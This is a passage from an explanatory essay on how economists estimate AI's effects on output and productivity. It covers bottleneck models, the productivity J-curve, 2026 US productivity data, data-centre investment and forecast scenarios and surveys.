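When a firm that adopts AI expands, it usually draws workers and equipment from elsewhere in the economy. Suppose a more productive courier firm hires ten drivers from its rival, and each now delivers 100 parcels a day instead of 80. The firm delivers 1,000 more parcels a day, but its rival delivers 800 fewer, so the city gains only 200. Business stealing can therefore raise total output if it moves work to more productive firms, but by much less than the winner's growth suggests. The gain is smaller still if drivers spend months between jobs.

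Capital also moves between sectors. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), data-centre investment is putting upward pressure on interest rates, but lower housing investment offsets this for now. Total investment has therefore risen by less than data-centre investment.

If every courier becomes more efficient, competition lowers prices and customers receive much of the gain. National statisticians can record this gain by adjusting spending for prices, if their price index captures the fall. If customers spend the money they save on restaurants and child care, where AI may have changed little, slow-growing sectors make up more of the economy and hold back overall growth. This effect, called Baumol's growth disease, also appears in the OECD model.

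The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) points out that most economic studies of AI estimate how much more firms could produce, but few ask what people would want the additional output for.

So far, AI has raised some prices. American consumer prices for a group of products that includes video, audio and computing equipment rose by nearly 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3% a year over the previous three years, 金融界 reports. The data-centre boom had made memory chips and storage scarcer, and software companies may have been charging for new AI features.

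A gain can also depend on inputs that AI doesn't supply, which economists call complements. An AI company that buys twice as many chips needs electricity to run them, and the wait for some gas turbines has grown from two years to more than five.

### Bottlenecks

Moll and Imas doubt that double-digit growth is near, even though they think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They argue that such growth requires five conditions to hold together:

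- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Somebody buys the additional output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

If each of the five conditions had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all held would be 33%. They are probably not independent. For example, AI that could automate research would also speed up automation elsewhere, so the combined chance could be higher.

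Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows explosive growth. Normally, extra machines add less and less output because there are only so many people to operate them. If machines need no people, this limit disappears. Suppose a million dollars' worth of machines produces a million dollars of output a year, firms invest a quarter of that output in more machines, and 10% of the machines wear out each year. Machines and output would then both grow by 15% a year.

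The bottleneck argument concerns the second condition. As automated products become cheap, spending shifts to whatever remains scarce, such as messy jobs, personal relationships and physical materials, so growth depends on those. Charles Jones calls these bottlenecks "weak links" in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. People today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, treats AI as the latest stage of automation that began at least 200 years ago. American growth has stayed near 2% a year for the last 150 years.

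A simple model shows how much weak links matter. Suppose that tasks combine to produce output Y:

Y = [s × a^ρ + (1 − s) × b^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here s is the share of tasks that AI can do, a is the amount done of each of those tasks, and b is the amount done of each remaining task. Both a and b start at 1. The number ρ is negative, and the further it is below zero, the less one task can make up for a lack of another. If AI increases a without limit while b stays at 1, a^ρ falls toward zero and output rises only toward (1 − s)^(1/ρ).

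| ρ | Gain if AI does half of all tasks | Gain if the people it replaces also move to the other half |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 19% | 138% |
| −1 | 100% | 300% |
| −0.65 | 190% | 481% |

When bottlenecks are strong, an unlimited supply of half of all work raises output by only 19%. Diminishing returns have a similar effect in the VOLT formula, where doubling output takes nearly nineteen times as much organisation capital.

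The best reply to the bottleneck argument, shown in the last column, is that workers move to bottlenecks. If everyone whose work AI took over moved to the remaining tasks, twice as many people would work on each, and output would more than double even with strong bottlenecks. AI could also help remove bottlenecks by designing better turbines or robots, which would increase s.

*AI and explosive growth redux*, by the research group Epoch AI, supports this reply with a larger model, in which ρ is −0.65 by default. In the model, growth above 30% a year requires AI to automate about 50% to 70% of tasks, but growth accelerates considerably long before full automation. Much stricter bottlenecks usually do not prevent this acceleration. Epoch AI describes the model's fastest results as far too aggressive to be plausible, so the model is better evidence that growth can accelerate despite bottlenecks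 than of when it will.

Economists who give weak links more influence get very different figures. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites a paper by Jones and Tonetti in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100.

How well the reply works depends on the bottleneck. A dispatcher can learn to look after patients within a few years, but retraining dispatchers will not make a gas turbine arrive sooner. Retraining, construction and permits all take up much of the 10 to 15 years that Moll and Imas discuss, which favours their position, but the reply is considerably stronger over fifty years.

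Moll has also backed the argument with a bet that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Winning would not confirm the 4–5% that Moll and Imas consider reasonable, because Moll would also win if growth reached 12%. Growth of 4.7% a year would double incomes in 15 years, while 16.6% would multiply them by ten.

### The productivity J-curve

Even when AI raises output, standard statistics may record the gain at the wrong time. Statisticians count an office as output when a firm pays its employees to build one, but they usually count only the cost when it pays the same employees to redesign the firm around AI. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson showed how this accounting can make measured productivity fall and later rise, a pattern called the productivity J-curve.

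Suppose the imaginary economy produces $100 million a year with a fixed number of workers and a fixed amount of recorded equipment. For five years, firms use $2 million a year of that capacity to reorganise around AI. Each $1 million of reorganisation permanently raises annual production by $150,000, starting the following year.

| Year | Total production ($ million) | Unrecorded reorganisation | Recorded output | Measured TFP growth |
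|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0 | 100.0 | – |
| 1 | 100.0 | 2 | 98.0 | −2.0% |
| 2 | 100.3 | 2 | 98.3 | +0.3% |
| 3 | 100.6 | 2 | 98.6 | +0.3% |
| 4 | 100.9 | 2 | 98.9 | +0.3% |
| 5 | 101.2 | 2 | 99.2 | +0.3% |
| 6 | 101.5 | 0 | 101.5 | +2.3% |

True TFP does not change in this example. In the first year, the economy produces as much as before, but $2 million of that output is reorganisation that nobody records. By the sixth year, firms have built up $10 million of unrecorded capital, which produces the additional $1.5 million. Statisticians see more output from the same recorded workers and equipment, so they attribute the gain to TFP. The additional output is real, but firms gave up $10 million of other production to get it.

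The error in measured TFP growth is approximately:

error = (r × ΔK − ΔI) ÷ Y

Here I is unrecorded investment, K is the stock of unrecorded capital in use, r is its annual return, Y is output, and Δ means the change since the previous year. In the first year, I rises by $2 million, so the error is −2%. In years two to five, I stays the same while K rises by $2 million a year, so the error is +0.3%. Unrecorded investment, however large, therefore lowers measured growth only while it is rising fast enough to outweigh the returns on earlier investment.

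Unrecorded investment can make official productivity figures much too low. Imas reports that Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting such investment connected with software and computer hardware would raise the level of total factor productivity (TFP) 15.9% above the official figure. In the Economic Innovation Group essay, Syverson adds that productivity can be understated for well over a decade with some technologies. According to the IMF (2026), AI companies may add to the problem because they often treat the cost of training large models as a current expense rather than as investment.

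### Real losses

Adopting AI can also cause a real fall in output, which better accounting would not remove. Suppose recorded output falls from $100 million to $98 million because drivers struggle with confusing new software. Nobody has built anything of lasting value, so a statistician with perfect information would still record $98 million.

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found a loss of this kind that was real rather than an effect of accounting. In their experiment, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks with early-2025 AI tools, although they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. Some of the losses in American factories were probably real too, since older plants dropped useful management practices.

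In its first year, a fall in measured TFP looks the same whether firms are building something useful or wasting time, but later figures help to distinguish the two. Output returns to $100 million once the drivers have learned the software, but rises to $101.5 million if the reorganisation succeeds. Before then, a researcher could check how employees spent their time or what a buyer would pay for the firm. Without such evidence, the J-curve can explain almost any disappointing productivity figure, so such a figure is not evidence for it.

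### American productivity in 2026

American labour productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. If the faster rate lasted ten years, output per hour would be about 7% higher than at the 2010s rate. Economists disagree about how much of the faster growth comes from AI.

In the Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo and colleagues consider earlier causes more likely, because the increase began mostly before generative AI spread. Syverson doubts that AI started the increase but thinks AI may be contributing by now.

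Brynjolfsson and Jason Furman, an economist who was previously sceptical, see more evidence of AI in the productivity figures. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the previous decade's average, and argued that the economy was entering the rising part of the J-curve. His argument relied partly on a revision that removed about 403,000 jobs from the official count while output growth remained strong. That is roughly a quarter of 1% of American jobs, so the revision alone raised measured output per worker by more than three years of Acemoglu's predicted effect.

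The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. Furman found that productivity was 2.2% above the level the Congressional Budget Office had forecast in January 2020. That is less than 0.4 percentage points a year over six years, compared with 0.7 points when the baseline is Syverson's figure for the 2010s.

Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026) describes an analysis by the economist Ernie Tedeschi, who found that output per hour had risen by 2.5% over the past year while total factor productivity (TFP) had hardly changed. Firms were using their existing equipment more intensively, as when a courier runs the same vans for more hours. Syverson writes that the faster growth since mid-2022 appears in TFP as well, so the two economists disagree about TFP growth as well as the role of AI.

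If AI is raising productivity, industries that use it more should have improved more. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that since generative AI arrived, productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than it usually does and much faster than in the whole economy. But if that sector made up 5% of the economy, an extra 4 percentage points of annual growth there would add only 0.2 points to national growth.

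Syverson compared all the main sectors and found that those with more AI adoption tended to contribute more to the increase, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. It more than doubled in strength when he left out retail, which had improved a lot with little AI. He warns against relying on that version, because researchers can strengthen almost any pattern by dropping inconvenient sectors. Tedeschi found that industries with high AI adoption were already improving faster before the pandemic.

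*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that a few industries accounted for most of the productivity gains. Industries that adopted more AI tended to have faster productivity growth, but adoption explained little of the change in how much each industry contributed to the total.

The official accounts have no separate entry for AI, so they cannot be used to measure its effect directly. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, therefore estimated the effect from industry data. In their main model, AI appears to raise productivity and reduce the use of other inputs, but the effects weaken when they change their assumption about when AI spread.

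### Data centres in GDP

AI investment is easier to find in the national accounts. Estevao (2026) reports in *AI Can Lift Global Growth* that US investment in information-processing equipment and software was 16.5% higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and argues that GDP would have been markedly weaker without AI. According to 金融界, Carollo and colleagues expect data-centre investment to exceed $880 billion a year, or more than 2% of GDP, by the end of 2027.

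The spending adds less to GDP than its full amount because about half of it goes to imports, mainly high-technology equipment. Chinn found an even larger offset in the third quarter of 2026. Growth also depends on the change in investment, not its level. If data-centre investment rose from 1% to 2% of GDP over two years, it would add half a percentage point a year to growth before imports and about a quarter of a point after them. If it then stayed at 2%, it would add nothing more, even with construction continuing at a record pace.

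These sums also assume that the builders, electricians and money would otherwise have been idle. If some of them would have been used to build houses, AI has added less to GDP than the accounts suggest.

### How large an effect the data could reveal

The formula for the sample size of a trial also gives a rough estimate of how many years of data economists need to detect a change in productivity growth. If annual growth varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, they need about 16 × (1 ÷ d)² years of data before the change and the same number after it, where d is the change in percentage points.

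| Lasting change in annual growth | Years needed before and after |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 |
| 1.5 points | 7 |
| 0.7 points | 33 |
| 0.25 points | 256 |
| 0.07 points | About 3,300 |

No plausible amount of national data could confirm Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 percentage points a year, but a change large enough to produce double-digit growth would be obvious almost at once.

The actual comparison is between about four years of data since mid-2022 and ten years from the 2010s. With the same assumption about chance variation, economists could reliably detect a change of about 1.7 points. The observed increase of 0.7 points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 1.9, so it is compatible with no lasting change and with an increase larger than the computer boom produced. If nothing else had changed, these data would rule out an average AI effect above about 2 points a year. They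 would not rule out a large effect that began recently, because economists could reliably detect an effect in the last year alone only if it were about 3 points or more.

Even this limit assumes that nothing else pushed growth up or down. If AI added 2.5 points while an ageing workforce and trade barriers subtracted 1.8, the figures would show the same 0.7. Unrecorded investment also widens the range. If it rose by an amount equal to 1% of GDP over the four years, before any returns arrived, measured growth would be about 0.25 points a year too low.

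Economists can reduce chance variation by comparing industries, because a recession or a pandemic affects many of them at once and the comparison cancels out much of that shared effect. But if AI makes software cheaper for every industry, or draws electricians away from all of them, the comparison cancels out that effect too.

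## How economists choose which quantity to estimate

Economists cannot yet read AI's effect from national statistics, so each study has to estimate something narrower or more hypothetical. That choice comes before any choice of data, and one model shows how much depends on it. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI performs 30% of the economy's tasks by the start of 2030. Their model then gives all of these results at once:

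| Quantity | Difference from an economy without AI, 2030 |
|---|---|
| Income from capital | +81% |
| GDP | +32% |
| TFP | +13% |
| Average wage | +10% |
| Total income from labour | +0.5% |
| Wages in management, professional, sales and office jobs | −11.5% |

Two economists who accept every number in the model could still report different effects of AI. One could report that it raises output by a third, and the other that it adds almost nothing to workers' total earnings. Both would be correct, and more data would not make their figures agree, because they measure different quantities.

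The doubling depends on a similar choice. From the same Census records, Beraja and Talamàs calculate a gain of 9% if AI saves firms two years of learning and 108% if it saves 47. Using separate records for each industry changes the result far less, from 108% to 92%. Data matter more when two studies estimate the same thing. Acemoglu forecasts TFP over ten years from savings on tasks, as do Aghion and Bunel, and their tenfold disagreement comes almost entirely from using different inputs.

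### What different users need

A central bank sets interest rates partly by judging whether spending will outrun what the economy can produce over the next two or three years. It therefore needs to know AI's effect on both output and spending in that period, and has little use for an upper limit on the effect in the distant future. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, which is roughly the right period, but they leave out slow-moving prices and the fall in spending that could follow if many people lost their jobs. If AI raised capacity by 3%, inflation might fall because worried workers spent less, or rise because firms' spending on data centres grew faster than the output AI added.

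A firm needs to know its own return on AI, which its accounts may not show. Suppose it costs every courier in a city $5 to deliver a parcel, and AI cuts this to $4.50. If they all adopt it and competition lowers the price by 50 cents, each earns the same profit per parcel as before, so a comparison with last year's accounts would show no return. But a courier without AI would now earn 50 cents less on every parcel, so adopting is worth 50 cents a parcel to each firm, before the cost of the AI.

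Governments plan pensions and debt over decades, so a single forecast is of limited use to them. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites one projection in which AI raises GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. A finance ministry would also want scenarios that show what happens if that projection is badly wrong. An estimate of the most that firms' learning could add to output helps a government decide whether to fund a large programme to spread know-how. If perfect learning could add only 2%, the programme would hardly be worth running.

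GDP may be the wrong quantity even for a government. A pension system that relies on payroll taxes depends on labour income, which in the extreme scenario is only 0.5% higher than without AI, although GDP is 32% higher.

### Identification and relevance

Data identify an effect if, with enough of them, only one value for it would fit both the data and the study's assumptions. The customer-support company's records identify how much the AI assistant raised its agents' output, because agents got the assistant at different times. More calls would make the estimate more precise, but no number of calls would show how much such assistants add to GDP, which also depends on what other firms do, where displaced agents find work and how prices change. Economists have to rely more on assumptions as their questions get closer to what a government wants to know.

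Beraja and Talamàs chose their question partly because existing records can answer it. They explain that a fully specified model, with equations for how firms learn and form beliefs, could evaluate many more technologies but would need strong assumptions. Without those assumptions, they can value perfect know-how combined with perfect screening, which nobody sells, but not a tool that helps existing firms judge their own prospects, which a business might buy.

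Acemoglu left out AI's role in research because of what he predicted about AI, not because data were lacking. According to MIT Sloan, he writes that his estimates would change considerably only if AI affected more tasks within the decade or became better at discovering things such as new materials and drugs. He does not list faster learning by firms among these changes.

Korinek and colleagues give a third kind of reason. They end their forecast at 2030 largely because their model doesn't include rapid progress in robotics. That omission may matter little over four years, but it would make a forecast for 2050 hard to defend.

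### What would prove each method wrong

Economists use five main methods to estimate AI's effects. In the table, "firm panel" means records that follow the same firms over several years. In a sufficient-statistic model, such as VOLT or Hulten's theorem, a few observable numbers are enough to determine the answer.

| Method | What it estimates | What it assumes | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
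| Experiment | The effect of one tool on the people in the trial | One person's use of AI does not affect another's results | The comparison group also used AI, or copied those who did |
| Firm panel | How much more firms with AI grew | Firms with and without AI would otherwise have grown alike | Firms that later adopted AI were already pulling ahead |
| Task-based sum | Savings on existing tasks over a set period | Tasks are separate, and early savings are a guide to later ones | AI does many more tasks, or saves much more on each, than the inputs imply |
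| Sufficient-statistic model (VOLT) | Long-run output after one specified change | Size reflects knowledge, and as many firms open as before | Firms that learn faster last for a different time than today's mature firms, or fewer firms open |
| Fully specified structural model | The effects of almost any change | Every equation, and every number in it | It fails to predict data that its builders did not use |

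When a test fails, some methods need only a new input, while others need a new formula. Acemoglu's inputs imply that firms will use AI on 4.6% of labour tasks after ten years. Korinek and colleagues put the share at about 1.4% in mid-2026, based on records of how people use Claude and a Census survey of firms. Even their modest scenario reaches 4% by 2030. If the share passed 4.6% well before 2034, Acemoglu's adoption figure would be too low, but economists could put a higher one into the same formula. By contrast, the VOLT formula itself would no longer hold if faster learning changed how long firms last.

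Beraja and Talamàs calculate what would happen if a perfect technology reached every founder, so slow growth over the next twenty years would not disprove the doubling. Researchers can still test the conditions behind it by following new firms that use AI to see whether they reach the size of older competitors sooner, and whether they then close at the rates the model assumes.

In firm panels, the choice of data can unintentionally change the question a study answers. Babina points out that some datasets record the invention of AI and others its use. Some cover systems that firms build themselves, as the hiring data used by Babina and colleagues mostly do, while others cover services that firms buy. Share prices reflect what investors expect. Two studies of "AI and productivity" can therefore disagree because they measured different activities.

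Structural models can answer the most questions, but they rely on the most assumptions that could be wrong. Korinek and colleagues solve 44 equations for every month to 2030. One number they had to choose is how readily the supply of capital responds to higher returns. With their choice, GDP in the extreme scenario is 32% higher than without AI. The gain would be 21% if capital responded a third as strongly, and 43% if investors supplied any amount of capital at the usual return.

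### Channels without data

Critics can fairly object that economists choose quantities for which data already exist. Task-based estimates exist partly because a US database lists the tasks in each occupation. Beraja and Talamàs cite the ready availability of their statistics as a key advantage, and IESE recommends the measure partly because many countries already compile the records. Nobody compiles comparable records of strategic decisions, so none of the headline figures include AI's effect on them, whether large or small.

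Economists can reply that one could assume almost any size for an unmeasured channel. Suppose strategic decisions determine between 5% and 50% of output, and AI improves their results by between 1% and 20%. AI would then raise output by between 0.05% and 10%. The highest figure is 200 times the lowest, a wider gap than the one between Acemoglu's estimate and the doubling. Nobody could say which end of the range is closer to the truth.

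Models of AI's effect on research can give very different results depending on what they include. Even in their extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues find that faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because researchers still have to do physical work such as running experiments. They call their innovation effects a likely lower bound because the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. They also cite a 2026 paper in which automating research can lead to explosive growth. Korinek is an author of both papers, so the difference doesn't come from rival schools of economists.

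The objection and the reply are both sound. Economists can partly address this problem by calculating how large a missing effect would have to be to matter. To raise Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66% to Aghion and Bunel's 6.8%, channels outside his formula would have to add about 6.1% to TFP over ten years. If strategic decisions determined 20% of output, AI would have to improve their results by about 31% for them alone to close this gap. Readers can judge whether an improvement that large is plausible without knowing the actual figure.

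### Scenarios

Korinek and colleagues deal with missing evidence by assuming values for it openly. For each scenario, they choose the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of that work on which people actually use it, and the productivity gain where they do. Multiplying the three together, with the gain in logarithms, and then by labour's 60% share of income gives approximately the rise in TFP. The modest scenario works out as:

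0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.0072, or about 0.7%

| Values for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Gain in TFP | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Gain in GDP | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

Each of the three inputs differs by at most a factor of about three between the modest and extreme scenarios, but the gain in TFP differs by a factor of 19. People who disagree about the total can see which of the inputs they disagree about. The GDP gains are larger than the TFP gains because firms also invest more. Korinek and colleagues note that the result of the substantial scenario is comparable to several earlier forecasts, including Aghion and Bunel's.

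A scenario is an if-then statement. The starting values for 2026 come partly from measurements, but the values for 2030 are assumptions. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* similarly distinguishes the company's Economic Index, which measures how people use AI now, from its scenario explorer, in which anyone can choose the inputs.

Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the three scenarios. A reader who treats the middle one as the most likely, or averages them to get 14%, is adding a judgement that is not in the model.

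The researchers also surveyed 10,980 American adults and ran the answers through the model. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario, but this depends heavily on how the survey asked about AI's abilities. Respondents expected AI to manage most of a list of eight tasks by 2030, which the researchers converted into 44% of all work. When office and professional workers instead estimated what share of their own working hours AI could cover, the median answer was 27%. The same conversion gives about 17% of all work, which would cut the estimated TFP gain by roughly 60%.

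The scenarios should become easier to tell apart after 2027, when almost all of the difference between them arises. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing. Other economic shocks could hide the early signs in GDP, so surveys of AI use and measurements of time saved may show the difference sooner.

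### Surveys of economists

Economists can also state their beliefs as probabilities. Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of the American economy in 2030 and 2050 from academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, the public and people with a record of accurate forecasting. Respondents gave overall forecasts first, then forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their cost and reliability.

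The median respondent in every group expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. Government and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run. The difference does not isolate AI's effect, because the question covered growth from all causes. Respondents may also have disagreed with the forecasters about immigration or retirement.

The median economist expected growth of 3.5% under rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, reports that economists gave this scenario a 14% probability on average. It calculates that GDP in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion economists already expect. That expectation includes a good deal of AI, so the difference from an economy without AI could be larger.

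The 3.5% is also far below the 15.4% growth in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, even though AI in the survey's rapid case can do physical work as well. Korinek and colleagues assume that by 2030 people use AI for 60% of the work it can affect, while Karger and colleagues specified only what AI could do and told respondents that regulation or social norms might delay its use. The 15.4% is growth in a single year, whereas the economists were looking as far ahead as 2050.

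Karger and colleagues then tested whether forecasters disagree mainly about AI or about its economic effects. They split the variation in long-run forecasts into differences between the three cases and differences among forecasts for the same case. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary that attributes only 5.2% of the variation to differences between the cases. If two equally likely cases had average growth forecasts one percentage point apart, that share would imply a standard deviation of about 2.1 points among forecasts for the same case. Knowing how capable AI would become would therefore resolve very little of the disagreement.

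This is good evidence that better tests of AI models will not end the argument about growth. But the calculation probably understates how much economists disagree about AI itself, because the three cases describe what AI can do by 2030, while the long-run forecasts are for 2050. If two economists agree about 2030 but expect very different AI in 2045, the calculation counts their disagreement as one about economic effects.

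Economists answering a survey can consider anything they know, including channels that no dataset covers, but their answers record beliefs rather than measure AI's effect. They might all overlook the same effect, and surveying more of them would not correct that. Many have also read the same studies, so forecasts that resemble Aghion and Bunel's estimate do not necessarily provide independent support for it.
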